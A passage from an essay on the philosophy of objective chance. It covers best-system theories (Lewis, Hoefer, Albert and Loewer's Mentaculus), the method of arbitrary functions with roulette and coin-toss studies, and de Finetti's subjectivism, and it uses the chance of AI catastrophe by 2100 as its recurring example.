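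Lewis answered the charge that his standards are subjective by denying that simplicity is only a matter of taste. He also hoped that one system would turn out to be far better than the rest by any reasonable standard. Where no system is, he thought that our concepts of law and chance don't clearly apply. So if systems with nearly equal merits gave AI catastrophe chances of 1% and 50%, neither number would be the right forecast. Schwarz adds that the definition uses a fixed set of standards, so chances wouldn't change if our tastes did. This makes them objective, but he admits it doesn't make them objectively *special*, since creatures with other interests might care about a different summary.

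### Fit in infinite worlds

Lewis's definition of fit has a technical problem. Suppose the coin tosses never end and one-tenth of them land heads. A system that sets the chance of heads at 0.1 should fit this world better than one that sets it at 0.5. But the 0.5 system gives the first $n$ results a probability of $2^{-n}$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of exactly zero. The 0.1 system also gives the sequence a probability of zero, so the two tie. Elga (2003), in *Infinitesimal chances and the laws of nature*, calls this the zero-fit problem. It also arises in finite histories if time is continuous, because the standard theory of radioactive decay gives zero probability to a single atom decaying at exactly the moment it does.

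Lewis hoped to use infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. Elga proves that they don't help. If an ordinary probability function gives history a probability of zero, then for every infinitesimal, some function gives history that probability and differs from the original only by infinitesimal amounts. We can therefore choose a version of the 0.5 system that fits better than a version of the 0.1 system, even though one-tenth of the tosses land heads.

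Elga's own repair is to judge a system's fit by how probable it makes the truths about a history that are simple to state, rather than by how probable it makes the whole history. A system fits well if it gives high probabilities to these simple truths overall. One such truth is that the long-run frequency of heads is 1/10. The 0.1 system gives this truth probability 1, and the 0.5 system gives it probability 0. The idea comes from Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, who defined a world as typical for a probability function if the function gives a positive probability to every simple truth about that world.

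Each of two systems may do better than the other on some simple truths, and Elga leaves the comparison imprecise in that case. He thinks this is a minor drawback, since Lewis was already hoping for a clear winner on simplicity and strength. The zero-fit problem is therefore much less serious than the question of who sets the standards.

### Whether a summary can explain

Most people would explain why about half of all tossed coins land heads by saying that each toss has a 0.5 chance of heads. Alan Hájek objected that frequentists can't give this answer, because they would be explaining the frequency with itself. *How chance explains* (Hicks and Wilson 2021) reports that Nina Emery and Katrina Elliott argue that best-system theories face a similar difficulty. On these theories, the chance is 0.5 largely because about half the tosses land heads. In *A Naturalist's Guide to Objective Chance*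 (2022), Emery argues that we should believe in probabilities that explain stable frequencies, even if those probabilities turn out to be very strange entities.

Lange (2023), in *A new circularity in explanations by Humean laws of nature*, gives the corresponding argument about laws. Facts in the mosaic help to explain why something is a law, and the law then helps to explain those same facts. Humeans such as Loewer usually reply that this isn't circular because the two explanations are of different kinds. The mosaic explains the law metaphysically, by making it a law, while the law explains events scientifically. Philosophers still dispute whether the two kinds of explanation can be kept separate.

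Hicks and Wilson instead avoid the circle by denying that chances explain outcomes. Suppose a laboratory prepares an atom of bohrium, with a half-life of about a minute, and it decays 30 seconds later. On their view, the preparation of the atom explains the decay, and the chance explains why preparing an atom in this way can explain its decay. Facts about the decay can help to explain why the preparation explains it without making the explanation circular. Similarly, someone who wants to show that stepping on a tomato plant explains its stunted growth will also mention facts about the growth, such as which branches died.

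This reply works well for single outcomes. For stable frequencies, Hicks and Wilson say that about half of the coins landed heads because people tossed them all fairly. Someone who shares Emery's view will want to know why fair tosses keep producing the same frequency century after century. A Humean can point to the physics of coins and hands, but at the level of basic laws the explanation ends with the pattern. Propensity theorists offer a further cause, but Eagle's complaint about "dormitive virtue" applies to it.

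## Whether best-system chances cover unrepeatable historical events

Best-system theorists agree that chances are the probabilities in the best summary of events, but they disagree about which events have chances. David Lewis thought that if the basic laws of physics are probabilistic, they give chances even to events that happen only once. Carl Hoefer restricts chances to the outcomes of well-defined setups, which excludes many one-off events. David Albert and Barry Loewer think that wars and elections have chances even if the basic laws are deterministic.

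### Lewis: adding up possible futures

Lewis held that an atom has a chance of decaying "quite regardless of whether there are any other similar coins or atoms". He was thinking mainly of small, local events, such as whether one tritium atom decays on a given day. But he also assumed that if some propositions have chances, so do their combinations, such as seven heads in eleven tosses. He said that only caution stopped him from assuming that every proposition has a chance.

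Loewer uses GRW, a version of quantum mechanics named after the physicists Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, to explain how a physical law could supply chances for large events. In GRW, the quantum state of the world usually evolves deterministically, but occasionally part of it collapses at random. Given the present state, the law specifies the possible later states and their chances. Each of those states has its own possible successors, so the possible futures form a branching tree. The chance of a whole branch is the product of the chances along it, and the chance of a proposition is the sum of the chances of the branches on which it is true.

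If the earlier illustration with rapid and slow AI progress described real chances, the 4% chance of catastrophe would be the sum of a 2.5% branch through rapid progress and a 1.5% branch through slow progress. This sum doesn't require a series of similar catastrophes. In GRW, the quantum state determines everything else about the physical world, including where people are and whether they are alive, so each branch either contains the catastrophe or doesn't. The present state of the universe may never recur, but GRW's law still applies to it, just as Newton's law of gravitation applies to an arrangement of planets that occurs only once. The evidence for GRW's law comes from enormous numbers of atomic events.

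On Lewis's theory, AI catastrophe has a chance if the best system's basic laws are probabilistic, though that chance may be very close to 0 or 1. If the basic laws are deterministic, Lewis thought that the chance must be exactly 0 or 1, and that the same is true of every lottery and card game.

### Hoefer: no chance without a setup

Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, calls that last consequence disastrous, because lotteries plainly have objective probabilities whatever physicists discover. He keeps the idea of a best system but applies it only to chances, not to laws. His best system is the one most useful to creatures with our limited knowledge and abilities. It can include chances about cards, diseases and trains that nobody could derive from physics.

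Hoefer compares chances to the shade of a wall in a black-and-white photograph. Each grain is black or white, but if about 40% of the grains in every reasonably large patch are white, the wall is objectively a certain shade of grey. ICREA, the Catalan research institution, describes his book *Chance in the World* (2019) as a defence of the view that chances are "pattern-facts" of this kind.

On this theory, every chance belongs to a chance setup. If someone tosses a fair coin, the chance of heads is 1/2. But Hoefer, following Alan Hájek, says that the chance that she tosses it is usually undefined. The chance that the coin will land heads today is then undefined too, since it would depend on the chance of a toss.

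A forecast about AI could have the same gap. Suppose that a certain type of AI system had a well-defined chance of causing a disaster once people put it in charge of a power grid. That wouldn't establish a chance of disaster by 2100 unless there were also a well-defined chance that people will build such systems and put them in charge of grids.

Hoefer doesn't object to single-case chances as such, because a setup doesn't have to occur often for its outcomes to have chances. Perhaps nobody has ever made a roulette wheel with 43 slots, but Hoefer is confident that the chance of the ball landing in the slot marked 00 would be 1/43. The slots would be the same size, people would spin the wheel and release the ball in varied, random-looking ways, and small differences in how they did so would greatly affect where it landed. Other roulette wheels confirm that under these conditions the ball lands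 in each slot about equally often. For the same reasons, the chance of 00 on a wheel with 234 slots would be 1/234, even if someone spun the wheel once and then destroyed it.

Hoefer's morning train is a less certain case. The 09:37 has a chance of arriving within three minutes of its scheduled time if its arrival times form a stable, random-looking pattern over many months. But if it is almost always late on Fridays and on time on Mondays, and the rest of the pattern keeps shifting, there is probably no such chance, although anyone with the records could still calculate a frequency. He admits that no sharp line separates genuine chances from mere frequencies.

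An event can also have more than one chance. A 39-year-old woman may have one chance of developing breast cancer within a year as a member of her age group, and another as a member of the smaller group who have breastfed. Hoefer regards both as objective, and says that someone who knows both, and knows that she has breastfed, should use the second. The woman would most like to know her own personal chance, but her life alone contains no pattern that could determine one. Physics might determine one, though Hoefer thinks it reasonable to doubt this, and he is sure that nobody could ever find out the value.

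AI catastrophe is more like the woman's personal chance than like the 43-slot wheel. Our century is one history with no repeated outcomes, and nothing in it corresponds to slots of equal size. Unless some broader pattern covers it, AI catastrophe has no chance on Hoefer's theory.

### How stable frequencies justify following chances

Hoefer insists on stable patterns because they let him justify the Principal Principle. Suppose the 09:37 train has a 0.85 chance of being on time and runs on thousands of mornings. On his theory, it follows that about 85% of the trains are on time and that the late ones are scattered fairly evenly through the years.

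Suppose someone has to guess how many of the next 20 trains will be on time. If she goes by the chance, she will guess 17. She will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, but over many guesses her errors will roughly cancel out. Someone whose credence is 0.6 will guess 12 and will usually be further from the truth. Hoefer's claim avoids the circularity that troubled propensity theorists because it is about what actually happens at most times and places, and it follows from his definition of chance.

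The argument so far concerns groups of 20 trains, but a person may need to know only about tomorrow's train. Hoefer replies that if she has a credence of 0.85 for each of 20 mornings, she already has that credence for the first morning, the second, and so on. If it is reasonable to hold that credence for all 20 mornings, it must also be reasonable to hold it for any one of them, unless she knows something that makes that morning different.

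Hoefer's argument is weaker when a setup occurs less often. Suppose that in all of history people spin 43-slot wheels only 800 times, and 00 comes up 32 times, a frequency of 1/25. If 12 of those 32 results come in the last 90 spins, the frequency in the first 710 is about 1/36. That is closer to 1/43 than to 1/25, so someone guessing the results of 50 consecutive spins would usually do better with 1/43. If the 32 results were spread evenly, 1/25 would do better. Hoefer accepts that following the chance isn't guaranteed to win in such cases, but thinks any loss will be small.

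The argument doesn't work for an event with no repetitions and no broader pattern behind it. A forecaster with a credence of 0.07 in AI catastrophe will be off by either 0.07 or 0.93, and she can't balance this error against others of the same kind. It makes no sense to say that 0.07 beats 0.5 at most times and places when there is only one. By Hoefer's standard, a number that we can't justify following in this way should not be called a chance.

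### The Mentaculus

Albert and Loewer's theory is far more ambitious. They call it the Mentaculus, after a book that a character writes in the film *A Serious Man*. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) explains that the title means "probability map of the universe". The theory has three parts:

1. The fundamental laws of motion, which may be deterministic.
2. The Past Hypothesis, which says that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy.
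3. The Statistical Postulate, which is a uniform probability distribution over the microstates compatible with that beginning.

*The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (Chen 2020) sets out the version for classical physics. A microstate gives the exact position and momentum of every particle. Each particle needs three numbers for its position and three for its momentum, so the microstate of $N$ particles is a point in a space of $6N$ dimensions. A macrostate is a region of this space containing all the microstates with roughly the same large-scale features, such as temperature and density. Entropy measures the region's volume on a logarithmic scale, so a low-entropy macrostate is a comparatively tiny region.

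The Statistical Postulate helps explain why ice melts in warm water. The laws of motion also allow the ice to grow while the water gets warmer, but only a minute fraction of the possible microstates would lead to this. If equal volumes of microstates are equally probable, melting is almost certain. Applied to the past, however, the same reasoning would imply that a half-melted ice cube had probably formed spontaneously from lukewarm water. The Past Hypothesis rules this out by requiring the universe to have started with very low entropy. *Arrow(s) of Time without a Past Hypothesis* (2018) explains that Albert and Loewer include both postulates in the best system because the postulates make it much more informative and only slightly more complicated.

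But the same postulates also give probabilities to events that have nothing to do with heat. If the laws are deterministic, each starting microstate leads to exactly one history. Any proposition about the physical world is therefore true in the histories that begin from some starting microstates and false in the rest. Write $C$ for AI catastrophe by 2100, $M$ for the present macrostate of the world, and $V$ for the volume of a set of starting microstates. Then

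$$P(C \mid M) = \frac{V(\text{those that lead to } M \text{ now and to } C \text{ later})}{V(\text{those that lead to } M \text{ now})}.$$

We can divide the starting region into a million cells of equal volume. If 1,000 of them lead to a world like today's, and 70 of those go on to an AI catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe, given a world like today's, is 7%.

Hubert (2021), in *Reviving Frequentism*, quotes Albert's aim of assigning a probability "to every formulable proposition about the physical history of the world". Hubert's example is France retaining the football World Cup in 2022. The Mentaculus also covers wars and elections, provided that the arrangement of particles determines who won.

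Lewis's theory doesn't allow the probabilities of statistical mechanics to be chances. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* (Meacham 2005) points out that Lewis makes a chance depend on the complete history of the world up to some time. Under deterministic laws, the complete history leaves only chances of 0 and 1. Statistical mechanics calculates probabilities relative to a coarse description of the world, so a different description can give a different probability. The probability of AI catastrophe might be 7% given the entire present macrostate, but 12% given only the facts that forecasters know. The first figure is the better candidate for today's chance, because it doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

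Most propensity theorists also cannot accept a deterministic Mentaculus, because they think chances between 0 and 1 require indeterminism. Albert thinks his picture requires a Humean view of chance, according to a review of his book *After Physics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The reviewer thinks Albert goes too far in ruling out the alternatives.

### Whether anyone could calculate or test the values

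Nobody could calculate the probability of an election result from the Mentaculus, because that would mean following possible histories of every particle in the universe for nearly 14 billion years. The theory is also incomplete. *Arrow(s) of Time without a Past Hypothesis* calls the Past Hypothesis a placeholder, since nobody has fully specified the starting macrostate, and Chen notes that the final details depend on a theory of quantum gravity that physicists don't yet have.

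The probabilities could still exist, just as there was a definite number of fish in the sea in 1500, though nobody will ever know it. But best-system theorists have some reason to worry if the probabilities can't be known, because much of the case for following their chances is that a good summary is useful. Hoefer says that individual chances too complicated to discover "may as well not exist" for science and planning.

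The lack of tests is a more serious objection. The uniform distribution is successful because it correctly implies that ice melts, gases spread out and eggs don't unscramble. As Hubert explains, many other distributions agree about which kinds of behaviour are overwhelmingly typical. Suppose someone changes the uniform distribution by doubling the weight of every starting microstate that leads to a world like today's and then to AI catastrophe, and rescales the total to 1. If the probability of catastrophe given the present macrostate was 7%, it is now

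$$\frac{2 \times 0.07}{2 \times 0.07 + 0.93} \approx 0.13.$$

The change can at most double the probability of any event. If the probability of an ice cube growing in warm water was one in a billion billion, it is now at most two in a billion billion. No experiment with ice or gases could distinguish the two distributions, but the probabilities they give for AI catastrophe differ by a factor of nearly two.

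Albert and Loewer have a good reply, which is that the altered distribution is much more complicated. It has to single out AI catastrophes, and a rule describing them in terms of particles would be immensely long. The best system will therefore contain the uniform distribution. In the world of 10,000 coin tosses, the frequency limited how far simplicity could move the chance, but a single catastrophe imposes almost no limit. If it happened, a system that had given it a probability of 50% would make history only about seven times as probable as a system that had given it 7%, and that gain in fit is far too small to justify a special rule about AI. So the probability the best system gives AI catastrophe hardly depends on whether the catastrophe happens.

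Hubert doubts that the probability the Mentaculus assigns to a single event has a clear physical meaning. Suppose someone tosses two coins once each and then destroys them, and the Mentaculus gives heads a probability of 0.4 for the first coin and 0.6 for the second. A person who knew this would bet differently on the two coins, but Hubert questions what physical fact about the tosses these numbers describe. Albert and Loewer can answer that a larger share of the possible starting microstates leads to heads for the second coin. Hubert then asks why that share should count as an objective probability of a particular toss, rather than just a number that the theory attaches to it.

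Hubert sides with von Mises, who said that the probability of winning a battle had no place in his theory, just as the physicist's concept of work doesn't apply to an actor reciting a part. He derives physical probabilities from the frequencies that almost all starting conditions of the universe would produce in a long series of trials, and leaves one-off events to other interpretations of probability, such as degrees of belief.

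### Whether a general theory can supply a chance by itself

For Lewis, Albert and Loewer, a probability counts as a chance if it follows from the best general theory of the world. Hoefer thinks this isn't enough. Suppose that on most mornings a calculation from physics gives a train a chance of about 0.3 of being late, but over its whole history the train is late only 15% of the time. Hoefer says a passenger should then have a credence of 0.15. The best system includes its probabilities for atomic events because they fit those events, and this doesn't guarantee that they will fit something as complicated as the arrival of a train.

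A defender of Lewis can reply that such a mismatch would be extremely unlikely. If the train really had an independent 0.3 chance of being late each morning, the probability that it would be late on 150 or fewer of 1,000 mornings is less than one in $10^{26}$. Hoefer can answer that this calculation relies on the probabilities he is questioning. On a Humean view, chances describe events and don't bring them about, so they can't prevent a mismatch. Hoefer is right that a mismatch is possible, but a physical theory that failed in this way for a great many trains, diseases and coins would fit the mosaic worse and worse, and would eventually need extra rules or be replaced by a rival. The success of a general theory is therefore a reason to trust the probabilities it implies for large-scale events that happen often, though it doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

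Events that happen only once don't provide this check. If physics implied a 7% chance of AI catastrophe and the number was a poor guide, we couldn't learn this from past cases. Hoefer can therefore say that the 7% has no support of its own. But his argument about the train is weaker here, because the passenger had a better number to use, the frequency of 0.15, and a forecaster of AI catastrophe has no such alternative. If Laplace's intelligence told her only that the best theory of the world gave catastrophe a probability of 7% given the present macrostate, it would be strange for her to stay at 50%. However, her reason for trusting the theory would be its success with atoms and ice, not any success with catastrophes.

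## The method of arbitrary functions: stable probabilities from deterministic dynamics

In Albert and Loewer's theory, changing the distribution over the universe's starting conditions could raise the probability of AI catastrophe from 7% to 13%. With a roulette wheel, by contrast, almost any smooth distribution of starting speeds gives red nearly the same probability, even though the laws of motion fix where the wheel will stop once the croupier lets go. The method of arbitrary functions explains this mathematically, and some philosophers think it shows how a deterministic world can contain objective probabilities.

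### Why red gets nearly one half

The German physiologist Johannes von Kries described the idea informally in 1886. According to Mazliak's *Poincaré's Odds* (2012), the mathematician Henri Poincaré made it rigorous in an 1896 textbook, which grew out of a course he taught in 1893–94.

Suppose a wheel has 36 equal pockets, alternately red and black, and no zero. It always starts from the same position, and a fixed pointer shows the result. The outcome then depends only on how hard the croupier spins, which we can measure by the number of turns the wheel makes before it stops. Each additional 1/36 of a turn brings the next pocket to the pointer, so red and black alternate along the scale of possible spins in strips 1/36 of a turn wide, which is finer than any croupier can control.

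A curve called a density is high over the spins the croupier is likely to make and low over the others. The probability of any range of spins is the area under the curve over that range, and the total area is 1. Neighbouring strips are narrow enough that a smooth curve changes little across them, so the areas over the red strip and the black strip are almost the same.

Suppose each strip has width $e$, the curve's slope never exceeds $M$ in absolute value, and the range of possible spins has length $L$ and contains a whole number of red–black pairs.

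1. Match each point in a red strip with the point a distance $e$ further along, in the neighbouring black strip. The heights of the curve at these two points differ by at most $Me$.
2. The strips are $e$ wide, so their areas differ by at most $Me \times e = Me^2$.
3. There are $L/2e$ pairs. Even if every pair favours the same colour, the total probabilities of red and black differ by at most $(L/2e) \times Me^2 = MeL/2$.
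4. The two probabilities add up to 1, so each differs from one half by half of that amount:

$$\left|P(\text{red}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le \frac{MeL}{4}.$$

Suppose the croupier's spins range from 10 to 20 turns and the density is a triangle with its peak at 15. A triangle with a base of 10 and an area of 1 has a height of 0.2. The curve rises by 0.2 over five turns, so $M = 0.04$, and

$$\frac{MeL}{4} = \frac{0.04 \times \frac{1}{36} \times 10}{4} \approx 0.0028.$$

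The probability of red is therefore within 0.3 percentage points of 50%. For this triangle it is exactly 50%, because the rising side favours one colour by as much as the falling side favours the other. With a lopsided density, the probability can differ from 50% by the full amount the slope allows. If the curve rises steadily from zero at 10 turns to 0.2 at 20 turns, its slope is 0.02, and one colour has a probability of 50.14%.

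For any symmetrical triangle the slope is $4/L^2$, so the bound simplifies to $e/L$, the width of one strip divided by the range of possible spins. The method fails when this ratio is too large. If a wheel has only two pockets and never makes more than one turn, $e/L$ is one half, and the bound allows any probability of red from 0 to 1. Butterfield (2011) remarks in *Less is Different* that even a "ham-fisted" croupier could fix such a wheel.

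Poincaré proved that the probability of red approaches one half as the number of pockets goes to infinity, however steep the density. Eberhard Hopf later kept the number of pockets fixed and let the spin speed grow instead. Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, doubts that such limits matter to real wheels, since nobody can spin one beyond a certain speed. The finite bound avoids this objection because it uses only the actual pockets and spins.

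The stable value needn't be one half. If a third of the pockets were red and spread evenly round the wheel, it would be one third. Another classic case is a needle dropped on a table ruled with parallel lines. If the needle is half as long as the gap between the lines, it crosses a line with probability $1/\pi$, or about 32%. Butterfield reports a proof that, as the lines get closer together and the needle shrinks in proportion, this value holds for almost any smooth distribution of landing places.

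### A test with 350,757 coin flips

The statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a coin-flipping machine. He found that a coin launched exactly the same way each time always lands the same way, according to Texas Public Radio's *The not so random coin toss* (2004). An ordinary toss is unpredictable because of the person tossing the coin.

Joseph Keller worked out the mechanics in 1986 for a coin that spins perfectly about a horizontal axis. If the coin spends half a second in the air and spins 20 times a second, it makes ten full turns and lands with its starting side up. With 5% more spin, it makes ten and a half turns and lands with the other side up. On a graph of spin against upward speed, the tosses that land heads and tails form alternating stripes, which get thinner as tosses get faster. Heads therefore has a probability close to one half for almost any smooth distribution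 of vigorous tosses.

But real coins wobble, and in 2007 Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery extended the model to include this. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains the geometry with an arrow that sticks straight out of the coin's face. As the coin wobbles, the arrow moves round a circle that usually leans towards the starting side, so the coin spends more of its flight with that side up. Diaconis and his colleagues measured the typical wobble from film of people tossing coins and predicted that a coin would land on its starting side about 51% of the time.

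The best earlier data were ambiguous. Janet Larwood tossed a coin 20,000 times starting with heads up and got 10,231 heads, while Priscilla Ku tossed one 20,000 times starting with tails up and got only 10,014 tails. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) report a much larger test, in which 48 people made 350,757 tosses with 44 kinds of coin, usually in sequences of 100. The tossers chose the starting side of the first toss at random and started each later toss with the side that had just landed up. They caught the coins in their hands and filmed themselves.

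The coins landed with the same side up as they started 178,079 times, or 50.8%, with a 95% credible interval of 50.6% to 50.9%. That count was 2,700 above half the total. If the true figure were 50%, the count would rarely have been more than 600 away from half. Heads came up 50.0% of the time.

Individual tossers' same-side rates ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%. The bias shrank as people made more tosses, perhaps because practice reduces the wobble.

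These results are good evidence that the probability has a basis in mechanics, because a physical model predicted the bias before anyone had clearly observed it. They also show that small variations in speed and spin have almost no effect on the probabilities, but that the amount of wobble does affect them, because it changes the relative widths of the stripes. Diaconis and his colleagues therefore had to measure how people toss coins before they could predict 51%. The probability of heads also depends on how one describes the toss. It is 50% if the starting side is random, about 51% if the coin starts heads up, and perhaps 60% if it starts heads up and the person with the strongest bias tosses it.

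### Physical probability or converging beliefs

The derivation of the bound assumed a smooth density. If a croupier made only spins that lie in red strips, red would come up every time, however many pockets the wheel had. Philosophers disagree about what justifies ignoring such distributions, and so about what kind of probability the one half is.

Strevens thinks the probability is physical. He calls a device microconstant if an outcome takes up the same share of every small, but not too small, range of starting conditions. He would like to define the probability as that share, but the workings of the wheel aren't enough to determine it, because a croupier could make only spins that land on red. So he also requires that in nearly all long series of actual spins on similar wheels, the starting speeds are smoothly distributed.

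He argues that counting how often red comes up isn't enough, because frequencies alone don't separate lawlike patterns from accidents. He imagines a country that has had 200 presidents, 20 of them named James. The frequency is 10%, but nobody would expect a tenth of any additional presidents to be named James. We would, however, expect about half of any additional spins of the wheel to land on red, because of how it works.

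Rosenthal (2012), in *Probabilities as Ratios of Ranges in Initial-State Spaces*, tries to do without the actual speeds. He identifies the probability of red with the share of possible starting states that lead to red, provided that this share is roughly the same in every region that isn't too small. "Too small" has to remain vague, since a narrow enough range of spins lies inside a single strip.

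Rosenthal discusses two difficulties with his own proposal. One is that the starting speeds might reliably favour red strips. He replies, following von Kries, that such a pattern would need a cause, which a proper description of the experiment would include. The other is that red's share of a region depends on how we measure spins. Someone could define a quantity, angular* velocity, that stretches the red strips and shrinks the black ones until red takes up 90% of every region. Rosenthal suggests that ordinary quantities are privileged because they give the simplest physics, but he regards the problem as unsolved.

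Marshall Abrams has a third physical account, which combines the causal structure of a device with frequencies in the actual world. In *Mechanistic probability*, Abrams (2012) considers it a virtue that the account defines no single-case chances. Rosenthal's probabilities also apply to types of process rather than single cases, because a particular deterministic spin has only one starting state. Strevens assigns a probability to a particular spin, but only if there are long series of spins on similar wheels. None of the three accounts gives an objective chance to an event that belongs to no repeatable type.

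Wayne Myrvold starts from belief instead. In *Beyond Chance and Credence* (2021), he develops the idea that some probabilities are hybrids of credence and physics. Suppose one observer is sure that the next spin will be between 10 and 14 turns, and another is sure that it will be between 14 and 20. If both have triangular densities, the bound puts the first observer's probability of red within 0.7 percentage points of 50% and the second's within 0.5. Their probabilities of red therefore differ by at most 1.2 points, even though they disagree completely about the number of turns. *Quantum Probability via the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (Bonds, Burson and colleagues, 2024) summarises Myrvold's position as the view that physics constrains what rational people should agree to believe. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist’s Guide to Deterministic Chance*, likewise builds chances from reasonable initial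 credences and the way a system evolves.

This approach applies to a single spin, since people can have credences about the speed of one spin as easily as about the speeds of a thousand. But it depends on ruling some credences unreasonable, such as those of someone who is confident that the spin will fall in a red strip but has no idea which one.

de Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, argues that none of this makes probabilities objective in virtue of a system's dynamics. The mathematics takes in one probability distribution and yields probabilities of outcomes. If the distribution we put in describes someone's beliefs, the result describes beliefs too, and if it describes frequencies, the result is a frequency. The method doesn't supply the distribution or tell us how to interpret it.

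She also denies that motion plays any special part. If the odd-numbered balls in an urn are white and the even-numbered ones blue, her credences about the numbers determine what she should believe about the colours, although nothing in the urn moves. De Canson accepts that the probability of red is stable, but doesn't think stability is a kind of objectivity. A quantity that is sensitive to its starting conditions is harder to determine than a stable one, but no less objective. If we consider only the spin that actually takes place, all the probability falls on its actual speed, so the distribution isn't smooth.

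De Canson seems to be right that the mathematics can't turn a belief into a physical fact. But Strevens and Myrvold both add a premise about the inputs, and for roulette wheels that premise assumes very little. Casinos have long relied on it without knowing the distribution of their croupiers' speeds. Her objection is stronger against anyone who applies the method to an event with no track record, because they have no frequencies of starting conditions to appeal to and can only judge which credences are reasonable.

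### Whether history works like a wheel

Individual lives may often be sensitive to small circumstances, as spins of the wheel are. Abrams (2012), in *Mechanistic Social Probability*, tells of a relative who was putting on his coat after a day of job interviews when a stranger noticed his name badge and invited him to one more. He got that job and stayed at the university for over fifty years. If he had put on his coat a little faster, he might have missed the interview. Abrams thinks such sensitivity is typical, and that it helps to explain why social statistics, such as the proportion of children who join gangs, change only gradually from year to year.

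But Abrams's argument concerns rates among many people, and small accidents tend to cancel out in large groups. If each of a million people independently has a 25% probability of doing something, the share who do it will almost certainly be within 0.2 percentage points of 25%. So a historical outcome that depends on what large numbers of people do may be almost certain, even if chance affects what each person does. In a few cases, chance at the individual level can still matter. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. If even a tenth of the voters had been as unpredictable as coin tosses, the margin would typically have varied by about 775 votes.

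Chaos doesn't guarantee that history resembles the wheel either. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow rapidly, as they do in the weather. This can ensure that very similar starting states lead to different outcomes, but a stable probability also requires the outcomes to be mixed in the same proportions everywhere. Imagine a machine on which red takes up 90% of every short stretch of slow spins, but only 10% of every short stretch of fast ones. A minute change in any spin can change the colour. But if $s$ is the probability of a slow spin, then

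$$P(\text{red}) \approx 0.9s + 0.1(1 - s),$$

which can be anything from 10% to 90%. Chaos may also leave the outcome we care about untouched. Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris a year ahead, but July will be warmer than January. (Chaos can amplify quantum randomness too, but that would be a different source of chance.)

What matters for AI catastrophe, then, is how the starting conditions that lead to it are arranged among those that don't.

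They could be finely interleaved. Suppose that AI systems in charge of dangerous equipment will make 10,000 serious errors this century, and that any one of them would cause the catastrophe if nobody caught it. Whether someone does depends on details such as who is looking at which screen, and one error in 100,000 gets through. If the errors are independent, the probability of catastrophe is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.095.$$

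The catastrophic starting conditions then make up about 9.5% of every region, so any reasonably smooth distribution will give about the same probability. Even the physical accounts might apply here, because although the catastrophe would happen only once, the near-misses would form a long series of similar events that researchers could study. But the 9.5% is stable only if the rate at which errors get through is stable. If careless management let one error in 10,000 through, the probability would be 63%, and the details of who is looking at which screen don't determine how careless managers will be.

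Alternatively, nearly all the starting conditions could lead to the same outcome. If the density is nowhere more than five times its average height, the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.5% when only 0.1% of the starting conditions lead to it, and at least 99.5% when all but 0.1% do. Either value is as stable as the wheel's one half, but people may have no idea which extreme is right.

Forecasters could be in this position if the outcome depends on a single technical question. Suppose that companies are going to use a certain method to train AI systems far more capable than people, and that catastrophe is almost impossible if the systems keep the goals their developers intended and almost certain if they don't. Whether the training method works doesn't depend on who looks at which screen. Nearly all the starting conditions compatible with today's world therefore lead to the same outcome,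 so the probability they support is close to 0 or 1. Two forecasters who don't know the answer might say 5% and 50%, and the method of arbitrary functions gives them no reason to converge. The two observers of the wheel agreed because each spread her credence over more than a hundred narrow strips, whereas these forecasters are dividing theirs between two possible answers.

In the remaining case, each outcome covers large patches of starting conditions. Suppose there are two training methods, one that works and one that doesn't, and the industry's choice between them depends on broad economic conditions in the 2030s. This is like the two-pocket wheel that never makes more than one turn. If the density falls steadily to zero between no turns and one turn, the pocket covering the first half-turn has a probability of 75%. If the density instead rises steadily from zero, that pocket's probability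 is 25%. Both densities are smooth, and nothing about the wheel favours one over the other. A propensity theorist or a defender of the Mentaculus might still claim that there is a correct value, but would have to derive it without the method of arbitrary functions.

History could combine these patterns. Suppose the LEAP experts' medians, 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, are stable because outcomes are finely interleaved within each scenario. Suppose also that large patches of starting conditions lead to rapid progress and other large patches lead to slow progress. If we again ignore any scenario in between, the overall probability could be anything from 2% to 10%, depending on the distribution someone assumes. The method would give the forecaster who arrived at 4% no reason to prefer her 25% for rapid progress to any other number.

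## Subjectivism: probability exists only as degree of belief

If no physical fact makes 25% the right probability of rapid AI progress, there may be no true value for that estimate to match. Stricter subjectivists think this is true of every probability, because they believe only in credences, or degrees of belief. David Lewis also called himself a subjectivist, but he accepted objective chances as well as credences.

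### De Finetti's thesis

In a 1974 preface, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reproduces, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and compared belief in objective probability to belief in phlogiston, fairies and witches. He meant that people have probabilities only because they are uncertain, and that they go wrong when they treat their uncertainty as a feature of the world.

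De Finetti treated uncertainty the same way whether it concerned the future, a forgotten past or a calculation not yet done. Someone guessing a distant digit of π without looking it up can give each possible digit a probability of 1/10, even though the digit is mathematically fixed. De Finetti concluded that subjectivists don't need to take sides on determinism.

Frank Ramsey had reached a similar view independently in Cambridge in 1926. He measured a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it, for instance by betting. He rejected intensity of feeling as a measure because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. *Subjective Probability* (Jeffrey, 2004) measures belief by the price of a ticket. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AI catastrophe happens by 2100 and nothing otherwise. If you think seven cents is a fair price, whether you are buying or selling, your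 credence is 7%.

Such a ticket is a poor investment because the buyer and seller may both be dead if it wins. Jeffrey's own example, a ticket on whether there was once life on Mars, has a milder form of this problem, because the answer may not come in the buyer's lifetime. He replies that the laws of probability should be the same for planets as for ball games. Bets that people can settle therefore show how credences about other matters should fit together.

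### Why not just any number will do

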